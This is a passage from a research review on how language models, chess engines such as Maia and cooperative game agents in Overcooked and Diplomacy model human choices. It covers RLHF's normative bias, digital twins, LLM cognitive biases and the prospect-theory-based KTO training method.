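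The reversal also appears within the long games. In the first round, assistants won by 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion. From the second round on, base models won by 82 to 4, 56 to 1 and 31 to 8. This comparison is useful because the one-shot games and lotteries come from other datasets, which could differ in many ways. Between the first round and later rounds, the game and the participants stay the same, and the main change is that the players have a history with each other.

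### Explanations for the reversal

Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training gives models a "normative bias", a tendency to predict what people approve of instead of what people do. In a long game, people bluff, retaliate and return favours, and raters would not endorse much of this in an assistant. A single decision leaves less room for such behaviour, so people stay closer to the norm and the bias harms predictions less.

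A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. Across the 2,416 one-shot games, human choices correlated 0.62 with the equilibrium. The assistants' predictions correlated 0.41 with it on average, and the base models' 0.28.

The mathematics of RLHF offers a mechanism. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the base model. With that penalty, the ideal outcome of training gives each response x a probability proportional to

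π₀(x) × exp(r(x) / β)

Here π₀(x) is the base model's probability for the response, r(x) is the response's reward score and β sets the strength of the penalty. This β is different from the one in Boltzmann rationality. Suppose a base model gives retaliation a probability of 30% and cooperation 70%, and raters score cooperation one point higher. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of cooperation by e², or about 7.4, and the probability of retaliation falls to 5.5%. If 30% of people do retaliate, the trained model badly underestimates how common retaliation is.

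However, the formula describes what a model writes as an assistant. Applying it to the model's predictions about people assumes that training the model's own behaviour also shifts those predictions. That is plausible, since the same network produces both, but Shapira and colleagues do not test it separately.

Their account also combines two norms. Raters are supposed to favour cooperation and fairness, but in the Nash equilibrium of a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, both players betray each other. Assistants beat base models 57 to 14 on one-shot games of this type too, so a general preference for nice behaviour can't easily explain their success. Shapira and colleagues mention a better explanation for these games, which is that textbooks discuss them at length and post-training may reinforce the textbook answer.

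They can rule out that post-training just damages a model's knowledge, because assistants would then do worse everywhere. It is harder to rule out that base models are better at using the earlier part of a transcript. From the second round on, the transcript contains the person's past decisions, and continuing a pattern in a text is what a base model learned to do. This would explain the results in long games without any normative bias, and might explain part of the gap on Psych-201, where most transcripts record a whole session of choices. Shapira and colleagues leave open whether the use of history causes the advantage.

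### Assistants that expect people to be rational

Liu, Geng and colleagues had already found that assistants overestimate how rational people are. Their 2025 paper, *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, tested five models from 2024, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 9,831 choices between gambles. They asked each model to predict what a human participant would choose, then compared its predictions with people's actual choices and with the option that had the higher expected value.

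When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices correlated 0.94 with expected value, while people's actual choices correlated only 0.48. Without that reasoning, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.28, so the model did not assume rationality under all conditions. GPT-4 Turbo, a related model, sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities completely when it answered directly. Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices. These predictions were less rational than its predictions for people, and closer to what people actually did.

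Reasoning made the predictions too rational, yet it improved their correlation with human choices, from 0.48 to 0.61 for GPT-4o. People choose the better gamble more often than not, so calculating expected values correctly helps predict their choices. Whether reasoning helped depends on the measure, however. For GPT-4 Turbo, the correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.64, but the average squared error got worse, from 0.137 to 0.160. With reasoning, the model gave one definite answer for each problem, even when people were evenly split.

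People make a similar mistake about each other. In an earlier experiment by Alan Jern and colleagues, participants saw 47 choices someone else had made between sets of sweets, and ranked them by how strongly each showed a liking for one particular sweet. Their rankings correlated 0.98 with those of a model that assumes the chooser is rational apart from some random noise. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same task, and with reasoning its ranking correlated 0.97 with the human one. They suggest that assistants seem human-like to users because assistants behave as people expect others to behave. RLHF would reinforce this expectation if raters judge answers by it, but Liu and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis. They tested no base models, so their results can't show how much of the assumed rationality comes from post-training.

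### Digital twins

In this research, a digital twin is a language model set up to answer as a particular person would. Start-ups already sell such twins for market research. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 new studies with 1,784 people who had previously answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, abilities and economic preferences. The researchers put all of a person's earlier answers into the prompt of GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, and asked it the questions from the new studies.

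Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between people and their twins averaged 0.20. Peng and colleagues also measured accuracy, which is 1 minus the average distance between the two answers as a share of the scale:

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
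| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The long questionnaire helped to rank people but hardly brought the predicted answers closer to their real ones. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics predicts 3 for both and is off by one point each time. If twins given the full questionnaire predict 3 and 5, the order is right but each prediction is still off by one point. This result is somewhat more favourable than the one from Psych-201, where a description of the person did not help at all. However, the twins had far more information and no earlier choices from the same task.

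The twins' answers varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes. Saxena and colleagues found the same weakness when they used language models in economic surveys. The twins also failed to reproduce some human errors. They did better than people on questions with a correct answer, and they did not show the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular.

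Peng and colleagues found an exception involving the default effect, people's tendency to stay with a preselected option. The twins did not show the effect in a newly designed experiment but showed it strongly in a well-known one, probably because descriptions of the well-known experiment were in the training data. A researcher who tests a simulated participant only on classic biases could therefore conclude that it is much more human-like than it is.

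Newer or more specialised models did not solve the problem. Peng and colleagues tried several, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the best correlation was 0.23, from GPT-4.1 with less random output. Twins built on Centaur did worse than those built on GPT-4.1. One would expect Centaur to do better if post-training were the only obstacle, but Peng and colleagues note that Centaur's older Llama base or the unfamiliar format may have held it back.

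### Biases that assistants show themselves

Other researchers find that assistants have many human biases. Most of these researchers ask the model to choose or advise, whereas the studies of Psych-201 and long games measured how well it predicts what a person will do.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put 16 classic questions to 12 assistants from 2023 and 2024, asking each question 100 times. Six questions concern preferences. In one, a person receives $1,000 and chooses between a sure $500 and an even chance of another $1,000. In a second version, they receive $2,000 and choose between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. The final amounts are the same in both versions, but most people take the sure option in the first and gamble in the second. The other ten questions concern beliefs, such as whether a run of heads makes tails more likely.

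The best assistants tended to answer the preference questions as people do and the belief questions correctly:

| Model | Mostly human-like on preferences (of 6) | Mostly rational on beliefs (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

As the models improved, their answers became more human-like on preference questions and more accurate on belief questions. Among the older models, Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to only one preference question, and Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly correct answers to only two belief questions. Bini and colleagues conjecture that RLHF makes the preferences human-like, while more data and computing power make the beliefs accurate. This remains a guess because they did not test base models, and the newer models also differ from the older ones in size, design and training data.

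The split has exceptions. In a forecasting task, large assistants predicted the next value of a random series well, but their forecasts five steps ahead continued trends for too long, as people's forecasts do. Smaller assistants made this mistake even one step ahead.

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared how several assistants and a representative sample of 285 Americans responded to moral dilemmas. People are often more reluctant to cause harm by acting than by doing nothing, which is known as omission bias. The assistants favoured inaction more than the human participants did. They were also more altruistic when self-interest conflicted with the common good, as one would expect if raters reward approved behaviour.

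In a second experiment, most of the assistants showed a bias that people don't have. They tended to answer "no" however the question was phrased. Such a model answers "no" both when asked whether to report a colleague and when asked whether to keep quiet, so its advice depends on the phrasing. Both biases appeared again in responses to everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

Cheung and colleagues also compared models with and without fine-tuning to find the source of the biases. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed both biases, while the pretrained version and Centaur showed neither. This suggests that the biases came from assistant training. Of these studies of biased choices, only this one compares models before and after that training.

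Measurements of this kind are fragile, though. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' moral judgements can change when the options are labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". In tests on another task, reported in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, Llama 3.1 picked the option labelled B about 77% of the time. Cheung and colleagues partly guarded against this problem by varying the wording, and omission bias persisted.

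### Copying a bias from the prompt

An assistant can also pick up a bias from its prompt. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 about two invented currencies of equal value, the Tenit and the Tana. When told that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, the models tended to favour Tenits too. They did so about as strongly when told that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, although anyone would prefer the larger sum, so that choice is not evidence of a liking for Tenits. The tendency weakened but did not disappear when following it halved the model's expected payoff.

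In another experiment, the prompt described people who were either loss averse or the opposite, and the models' own choices shifted in the same direction. The number of people described, 10,583 or 43, made no difference.

Yechiam and Tarabeih then gave the models summaries of real research on loss aversion. Without a summary, GPT-4o was almost neutral, with a loss-aversion parameter λ of 1.09. Its λ rose to 1.79 when it was given the abstract of the meta-analysis by Brown and colleagues, which reports an average of about 1.96 in people. It was 1.04 when the summary came from a paper that found almost no loss aversion in people. Qwen2.5 changed in the same direction but much less, reaching 1.17 after the first abstract.

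Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that papers describing a behaviour as a bias can lead models to adopt it. Their design exaggerates this effect because they told the models to answer using only the information provided, so a model that relied on a paper's abstract was partly following instructions. But Bini and colleagues found a similar effect when they gave assistants a summary of prospect theory and told them to avoid the mistakes it describes. Rational answers fell by about 29% and human-like ones rose by about 20%. Simply asking the assistants to act as a rational investor worked better, but raised rational answers to the preference questions by only 4.3%.

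### The argument that models amplify human distortions

In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) make the broadest case against the idea that assistants are too rational. They argue that language models exaggerate human biases, that these biases often get worse in newer models, and that training on human preferences hides them. For example, they note that models that describe African Americans positively when asked directly have assigned lower-status jobs to speakers of African American English than to people who say the same thing in standard English. They think post-training teaches a model to give the unbiased answer but leaves the biased association in place.

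This is a commentary with no new experiment, and most of its evidence concerns social prejudice rather than gambles or reasoning. It says that models reproduce the whole human catalogue of cognitive biases, but it does not discuss contrary evidence. Binz and colleagues cite several studies in which human-like errors disappeared from newer models, including one by Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski on reasoning problems.

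Some of the evidence for amplification also has caveats. In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, Lehr, Lothe and Banaji (2026) found that GPT-4o showed a larger bias than human participants when judging people's competence from their faces. But they had told the model to rely on its instincts when uncertain, and they want to test whether the difference persists without that instruction.

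### Whether the findings conflict

Marin-Llobet and colleagues accurately cite the moral-dilemma study by Cheung and colleagues as evidence that models amplify biases. Binz and colleagues mistakenly cite it as evidence that biases give way to rational behaviour in post-trained models. The result still agrees with the main finding from Psych-201, because an exaggerated bias lowers behavioural fit.

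Suppose 60% of people would leave things as they are in some dilemma, and an assistant gives that answer a probability of 95%. The assistant has a stronger omission bias than people do, and its score (negative log-likelihood, lower is better) is 1.23, compared with 0.67 for a model that gives 60% and 0.69 for one that gives 50%. An overly rational model also scores badly, so a worse score shows that a model has moved away from people, but not whether it has become more biased or more rational. Psych-201 contains the human data from Cheung and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that paper.

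The results on lotteries look harder to reconcile. Assistants beat base models there in the contest run by Shapira and colleagues, but on Psych-201 post-training reduced fit in every domain, including risky choice. The measures are different, however. Shapira and colleagues correlated each model's probability with the share of people who chose a lottery. A correlation rewards a model for putting the problems in the right order and ignores whether its probabilities are too extreme. The invented numbers below show how far the two measures can diverge:

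| | Share of people who choose the riskier lottery | Base model's prediction | Assistant's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 40% | 60% | 5% |
| Problem 2 | 60% | 55% | 50% |
| Problem 3 | 80% | 65% | 95% |
| Correlation with people | | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Negative log-likelihood | | 0.66 | 0.85 |

The assistant orders the problems perfectly but fits individual choices worse than a coin toss would. Both published results could therefore be right. Checking this would require scoring the lottery predictions by log-likelihood as well. The difference in measure can't explain the whole reversal, because Shapira and colleagues scored the first rounds of the long games on individual decisions and assistants did better there too. The history in the transcripts probably also matters, because a participant in Psych-201 typically makes many choices in a row, while each lottery problem stood alone.

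Bini and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus make human-like choices on many preference questions, while Liu and colleagues found that models of the same generation assume people are almost perfectly rational. These findings come closest to a real contradiction. The difference between predicting people's choices and making choices does not explain it, because Liu and colleagues got similar results when they asked the models to choose for themselves.

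The choice of questions might explain the difference. Bini and colleagues used famous problems, several from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper on prospect theory, and the training data must contain many discussions of how people answer them. Liu and colleagues used thousands of gambles that few people have written about. Similarly, the digital twins reproduced the default effect in a classic experiment but not in a new one. GPT-4o was nearly neutral toward losses until a prompt described loss aversion, which also suggests that assistants reproduce the literature on a bias more readily than the bias itself.

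This explanation is incomplete, because the belief questions are just as famous and the best assistants answered them correctly. The literature may matter differently here, since it gives a right answer to a question about coin tosses, whereas a person who prefers a sure $500 to an even chance of $1,000 hasn't made a mistake. A model trained on both literatures could give the accepted answer in each case, and so appear rational about beliefs and human about preferences. Testing base models on the 16 questions, with new amounts and stories, would help separate recall from the effect of post-training.

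## Chess, Overcooked and Diplomacy: AI that has to play with people

An agent that plays a game with people can assume that they play perfectly, or it can use a model of how they really play. The better choice depends on the game. A chess program can win without any information about its opponent, so a model of human chess is mainly useful for other purposes, such as teaching. In a cooperative game, the agent's score depends on what its partner does, so a wrong assumption about the partner lowers that score.

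### Maia and the prediction of human chess moves

Chess programs have been stronger than any person since about 2005. To give people a fair game, chess sites weaken the programs, usually by limiting how many moves ahead they search. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young et al., 2020) tested whether a weakened program plays like a weaker person. It measured how often each program chose the move the person had made in positions from games on Lichess, a free chess site.

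Stockfish, a leading engine that relies on search, matched between 33% and 41% of human moves. Every version predicted strong players better than weak ones, and the version that searched deepest predicted even fairly weak players best. Limiting the search therefore made Stockfish easier to beat without making it play like a beginner. Leela, which learns by playing against itself, matched up to 46%, but each version predicted players of all levels about equally well.

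Maia uses the same kind of network as Leela but learns from human games. It consists of nine separate networks, each trained on 12 million games between players in one 100-point rating band, from 1100 to 1900. The average rating on Lichess was 1525. Each network learns to predict the move the person made, good or bad, so the objective is behavioural fit, as it is for Centaur. Maia chooses its move without searching ahead, because even a short search lowered its accuracy at predicting human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points.

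Each network was most accurate, at between 50.8% and 52.9%, on players rated close to those it had learned from. The worst combination, the 1900 network predicting players rated 1100, still matched 46% of moves. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg define a blunder as a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. All the programs predicted bad moves less accurately than good ones, but Maia almost always beat Leela on blunders too. A separate network learned to predict whether a person was about to blunder, which could help a coach pick out difficult positions.

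An accuracy of 53% is better than it sounds, since players with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) points out that accuracy checks only the model's top choice, and so misses the natural variability of human decisions. Negative log-likelihood, the measure used for Centaur, accounts for that variability.

### From rating levels to individual players

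Maia-2, released in 2024, replaced the nine networks with one that takes the players' ratings as an input. According to *Playing Dumb* (2026), Maia-2 sorts ratings into 11 categories, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. A teacher can keep the position fixed and change only the rating to see which mistakes a pupil is likely to make and which ones better players stop making.

Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, introduced Maia-3, which set a new record on a test set of 884,049 positions from fast games:

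| Model | Human moves matched |
|---|---|
| Maia (network nearest the player's rating) | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 53.7% |
| Allie, an earlier specialised model | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

The three best models all had information about earlier moves or positions in the game, whereas the versions of Maia and Maia-2 in this comparison had only the current position. Maia-3's accuracy rose substantially when Monroe and colleagues gave it the seven previous positions, probably because earlier moves reveal a player's plans and weaknesses. Having the earlier moves may also explain how GPT-3.5 beat two specialised models.

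Monroe and colleagues trained the same network design on Leela's games against itself. That version added more than 100 points to Leela's rating and helped it beat Stockfish in several tournaments. The same design can therefore produce either a human-like player or a superhuman one, depending on whose moves it learns to predict.

Other researchers have tried to model individual players. According to *Matilda* (2026), fine-tuning Maia on one person's games improved accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points but required at least 5,000 games. With about 1,000 games, the unmodified Maia was often better. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) describes a later system, Maia4All, that needs only about 20 games. The system first learns the styles of "prototype" players with thousands of recorded games. It then compares a new player with these prototypes and uses the match as a starting point.

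Such a model could serve as a practice opponent that plays like a particular rival, or predict a pupil's likely errors for a tutoring program. Monroe and colleagues suggest using it for tutoring, but they measured how well Maia-3 predicts moves, not whether pupils learn more with it.

### Why a perfect partner is the wrong assumption

In chess, a wrong assumption about the other player does little harm. A program that prepares for the best reply can only gain if the opponent plays something worse. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a small competitive game in which the program's predicted score is 3 points, but it gets 7 because its opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative version, the predicted score is 8 points, but the program gets only 1 because its partner doesn't do their part of the joint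 plan.

Carroll and colleagues studied the problem in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns the team 20 points.

Suppose that one soup is ready and a second pot still needs an onion. The agent and the person each have to decide what to fetch, and the person happens to be standing nearer the onions. These invented payoffs show how well the team does:

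| | Person fetches an onion | Person fetches a dish |
|---|---|---|
| Agent fetches a dish | 8 | 1 |
| Agent fetches an onion | 2 | 6 |

The best joint plan is for the agent to fetch a dish and the person an onion. An agent that expects a perfect partner will therefore fetch a dish. But suppose that people in this position fetch the onion only 30% of the time, because they have their eye on the finished soup. Then the two choices are worth:

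Fetch a dish: 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.1

Fetch an onion: 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 6 = 4.8

An agent that plays the best response to a perfect partner scores 1.7 points lower than one that plays the best response to a real partner. Both agents maximise expected value and differ only in how they model the person. A rational agent therefore needs an accurate model of its less rational partners.

But the human model doesn't have to be exact. Fetching an onion is the better choice whenever the person fetches one less than 45% of the time. An agent that estimates 10% is badly wrong about the person but still makes the right choice. If it estimated 60%, it would do no better than an agent with no human model.

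### Overcooked with real people

Game-playing agents usually train by self-play, practising with copies of themselves. In a cooperative game, the copies settle on habits that work only among themselves. Carroll and colleagues watched self-play agents use only one of two pots, then wait for a person to deliver soup from it while the person was busy filling the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents kept going round in one direction and colliding with people until the people gave way.

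To train an agent for human partners, Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens. They used half of these games to train a network to copy human moves, a method called behaviour cloning. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second agent to score well with this clone as its partner. The clone sometimes got stuck, so the researchers added a rule that made it move at random when this happened.

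In the 2019 experiment, 60 people each played in all five kitchens with one kind of agent. Overall, the agent trained with the clone scored higher than the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and an agent trained with a small population of other agents (p < 0.01). It scored higher than the other agents in three kitchens and about the same as the best of them in the other two. In some kitchens, it and its human partner scored significantly higher than pairs of people did.

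The evidence for the first comparison is not very strong. Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games because the recording was broken or the person seemed to be testing the agent instead of cooperating. When they put the uncooperative games back in, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

The advantage was also smaller than in simulations with a second clone as the partner. Carroll and colleagues suspect that real people learned to work around the self-play agent's habits, which a clone can't do. In the two kitchens where the agent trained with a clone had no clear lead, the clone was a very poor model of people. This is consistent with a human model helping only when it is accurate enough to improve the agent's choices.

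Another possible explanation is that practising with a clone, which behaves more erratically than a self-play agent, simply prepares an agent for a wider range of situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, but later experiments give it some support.

### Imperfect partners that are not copied from people

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained 32 Overcooked agents by self-play and saved a copy of each before, midway through and after training. A new agent then learned to cooperate with all of these copies. In a study with 114 people, teams with this new agent delivered more soup than teams with an agent trained alongside a model that imitated human play (p < 0.001). People also preferred the new agent as a partner.

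Together, a simulated human and an agent that had also practised with the weaker versions made 10.6 deliveries per game, compared with 4.7 when the agent had practised only with fully trained partners. With a partner that moved at random, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0. An agent therefore has to practise with imperfect partners, but in this game their imperfections don't have to come from human data.

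The comparison is somewhat unfair to human data, because Strouse and colleagues trained their clone on half of just five games per kitchen, although the games were long. A better clone might have done better. Their method also assumes that the person wants what the game rewards. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the counterexample of a person who dislikes onions and gathers only tomatoes for the soup. An agent trained by the method of Strouse and colleagues ignored this and added onions, which made the soup worthless. Its practice partners had varied in skill, but none had preferred tomatoes.

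More recent agents try to identify what kind of partner they have during the game. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) shows that they need to keep doing this throughout. When the researchers changed the partner halfway through, an agent that had fixed its belief about the first partner's strategy scored much worse in the second half. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), an agent predicts a person's next task and uses the prediction to choose its own. For example, if it predicts that the person will deliver a soup, it starts on the onions for the next one. With real people, it had a higher average score in all five kitchens than versions that used the prediction less or not at all.

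In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (November 2026), Zhang, Liang and colleagues varied both the partners and the kitchens during training. They also trained their agent to predict the next state of the game, which is hard to do without predicting the partner's move. They tested it with 73 people in two kitchens that were not in its training. It scored significantly higher than all five earlier methods, even though four of those had been trained in the two test kitchens.

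The agent predicted people's movements better than chance, and its internal estimate of a person's skill loosely tracked their self-reported experience. It also used such estimates in games with simulated partners. In one situation, it put its onion in the nearest pot if the partner was skilled, because a skilled partner would probably fill that pot. With a weaker partner, it used a different pot so that at least one soup would get cooked. The agent learned something like a model of imperfect partners without any human data. Zhang and colleagues did not test an agent trained on human data in the study with people, so it is unclear whether such data would help further.

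People are still harder for AI agents to play with than other agents are. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), 40 people played with agents trained by several methods, and scores were generally lower than when agents played with each other.

### Keeping a Diplomacy agent close to human play

Strouse and colleagues warn that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large population of practice partners, and Diplomacy may well be such a game. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and all move at the same time. Only one can win outright, but a player who never cooperates will rarely get far. In the "no-press" version, the players can't talk, so they show their intentions through their moves, for example by supporting a neighbour's army.

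*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compares learning to play with people to learning their language. Agents that learned to communicate only through self-play would almost certainly not end up speaking English, however long they trained. An earlier self-play agent, DORA, was superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy but played the full game badly with anyone except copies of itself.

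The solution builds on a method from Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. A network first learns to imitate human games. The agent then looks for moves that score well, but it pays a penalty for departing from the imitation network. It maximises

U(π) = u(π) − λ × D_KL(π ‖ τ)

Here π is the agent's policy, meaning the probability it gives to each move, and u(π) is its expected score given how the others play. The imitation network's policy is τ, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the two policies differ:

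D_KL(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) × ln(π(a) / τ(a)), summed over all moves a

It is zero if the policies are identical, and it becomes large if the agent often makes moves that people hardly ever make.

The best policy follows the same formula as the ideal outcome of RLHF, with the imitation network in place of the base model, the expected score in place of the reward and λ in place of β. Suppose people make a cautious move 80% of the time and a bold one 20% of the time, and the bold move adds 0.1 to the expected score. The agent makes the bold move 22% of the time with λ = 1, 40% with λ = 0.1 and over 99.9% with λ = 0.01.

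Bakhtin and colleagues' agent, Diplodocus, uses different values of λ for the other players and for itself. When it plans a move, it assumes each player's λ could be anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.1, so it expects some to play much like the imitation network and others almost purely for points. After the first turn, it picks its own move with λ = 0.0001. This lets it predict human errors without making most of them itself. Diplodocus also learns the value of positions by self-play, and using the penalty throughout keeps it from drifting away from human conventions.

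### Results against people and other agents

Bakhtin and colleagues ran a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent, and nobody knew which player was the agent. A player's score depends on how many supply centres they hold at the end, and the scores in each game add up to 100%, so the average is about 14%. The second column of results comes from separate games among AI agents:

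| Agent | How it trained | Score with people | Score with other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play, kept closer to human play | 27% ± 4 | 28% ± 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play, kept less close to human play | 26% ± 4 | 29% ± 1 |
| BRBot | Best response to the imitation network | 23% ± 4 | 18% ± 1 |
| DORA | Self-play from scratch | 13% ± 3 | 13% ± 1 |

The margins are one standard error. The two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third among the 43 human and AI players who had played at least five games, and DORA ranked 32nd. DORA's deficit is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but the difference between Diplodocus and the best people is well within the margin of error.

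Three experts reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which. One wrote that DORA failed to "account for vindictiveness over always playing best". As Turkey, it kept playing as if Russia would not attack. All three experts named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent, but they disagreed about which one. One called Diplodocus-Low very weak.

BRBot also had a model of people. It learned to play against the imitation network, which blunders more often than real players do, so some of what it learned works only against the network. In the tournament, its score was too close to Diplodocus's to tell which was better, but among other agents BRBot was clearly worse. A model that underestimates how well people play can mislead an agent, just as assuming perfect play can.

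Starting from human data is not enough either. Another agent first learned to imitate human play, then trained by ordinary self-play with no penalty. It scored only 15% among other agents, and it predicted human moves less accurately as training went on.

### Limits of modelling human players

Copying human moves limits how strong an agent can become. Bakhtin and colleagues note that imitation networks in chess, Go and Diplomacy usually play worse than the people they learned from. This hardly matters for Maia, which is meant to play like people of a given strength. An agent meant to win needs to use the imitation network to model other players and choose its own moves by search or reinforcement learning. In simulated Overcooked games, the human clone was generally a worse partner than the agent that had trained with it.

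Human data also describe some people better than others. Maia's training data stopped at a rating of 1900, and its accuracy fell for stronger players. About 10% of Lichess players were rated above 2000 and 5% below 1000. Monroe and colleagues partly corrected for this imbalance by sampling games so that all skill levels counted equally in Maia-3's training. But a model of a group can still predict an individual badly. If half of all cooks go clockwise round a kitchen and half go anticlockwise, a model of the average cook gives each direction a probability of 50%, which doesn't help an AI avoid colliding with a particular cook.

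A model that predicts how people play can be used to cooperate with them or to beat them. The network that predicts blunders could help a coach to warn a pupil, or help a rival to steer the pupil into positions where people tend to go wrong. One of the Diplomacy experts thought that BRBot did best when "benefiting from severe mistakes" by its neighbours. The two uses are hard to separate in Diplomacy, because an agent that can predict when an ally will trust it can also predict when a betrayal will succeed. Models of individuals make it easier to steer people, in games or outside them, and a username may not keep a player anonymous. Monroe and colleagues cite earlier work that reliably identified chess players from a few of their games.

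## Human biases written into the training objective

The agents for Overcooked and Diplomacy learned about human error from recorded games or from imperfect practice partners. Some researchers instead build a psychological formula for a bias into the training procedure. The developers of KTO and humanline, two methods for training language models, borrowed from prospect theory to get better answers or cheaper training. Other researchers wanted the AI itself to behave more like a person, and gave trading agents loss aversion or proposed giving advanced AI human weaknesses to make it safer.

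### How KTO scores an answer

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative to RLHF, trains the language model directly on people's comparisons of answers, without a separate reward model. Labels of "good" or "bad" on single answers are cheaper and faster to collect than comparisons. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu et al., 2024) introduces a method for such labels, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which treats each answer as a gain or a loss.

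In a gamble, the outcome is an amount of money. In KTO, it is a log-probability ratio:

r = ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and π_ref(y) is the probability from a reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage of training. If training has tripled an answer's probability, r is ln 3, or about 1.1. In the formula for the ideal outcome of RLHF, r rises with an answer's reward, so it can replace the reward in comparisons between answers to the same prompt.

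The reference point z₀ is the average of r over everything the model might write, which is the KL divergence between the two models. Calculating it exactly would take too long, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it. In each small batch, they match every prompt with an answer to a different prompt, average the log ratios, and use zero if the average is negative. If training makes all polite answers more likely, whatever the question, r rises for the good answers, but so does z₀. The loss therefore hardly improves until the model learns what was good about those particular answers.

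The value function compares r with the reference point:

v = λ_D × σ(β × (r − z₀)) for a good answer

v = λ_U × σ(β × (z₀ − r)) for a bad answer

The function σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)) rises from 0 to 1 and is steepest at t = 0. It replaces prospect theory's power function, which made training numerically unstable. The parameter β sets how quickly the curve levels off, and λ_D and λ_U are the weights of good ("desirable") and bad ("undesirable") answers. The loss is the average over all answers of each answer's weight minus its v, so training raises r for good answers and lowers it for bad ones.

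For example, let β = 0.1, z₀ = 2 and both weights be 1. A good answer with r = 5 has a value of σ(0.3) = 0.57 and a loss of 0.43. If r is −40 instead, the loss is 0.99, but the curve there is almost flat, so the answer affects the update only about a seventeenth as much. This is the diminishing sensitivity of prospect theory. It can limit the harm from wrong labels, since an answer labeled "good" may be mislabeled if training has made it far less likely, and such answers have little effect on KTO's updates. But KTO can also learn too little from good answers that are hard to learn.

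### What KTO achieved and how human it is

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested KTO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, mostly from the Pythia family and the first generation of Llama. They split each existing preference pair into one good answer and one bad answer. KTO matched or beat DPO, even though splitting the pairs removed the information about which answers belonged together. On a version of Mistral 7B, replacing DPO with KTO raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, from 40.0% to 53.5%. With Llama 7B, KTO still did better than DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the good answers.

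These results are for models from 2023 and 2024. In the later humanline experiments on Llama 3 8B, KTO did not outperform DPO when both used a fixed dataset.

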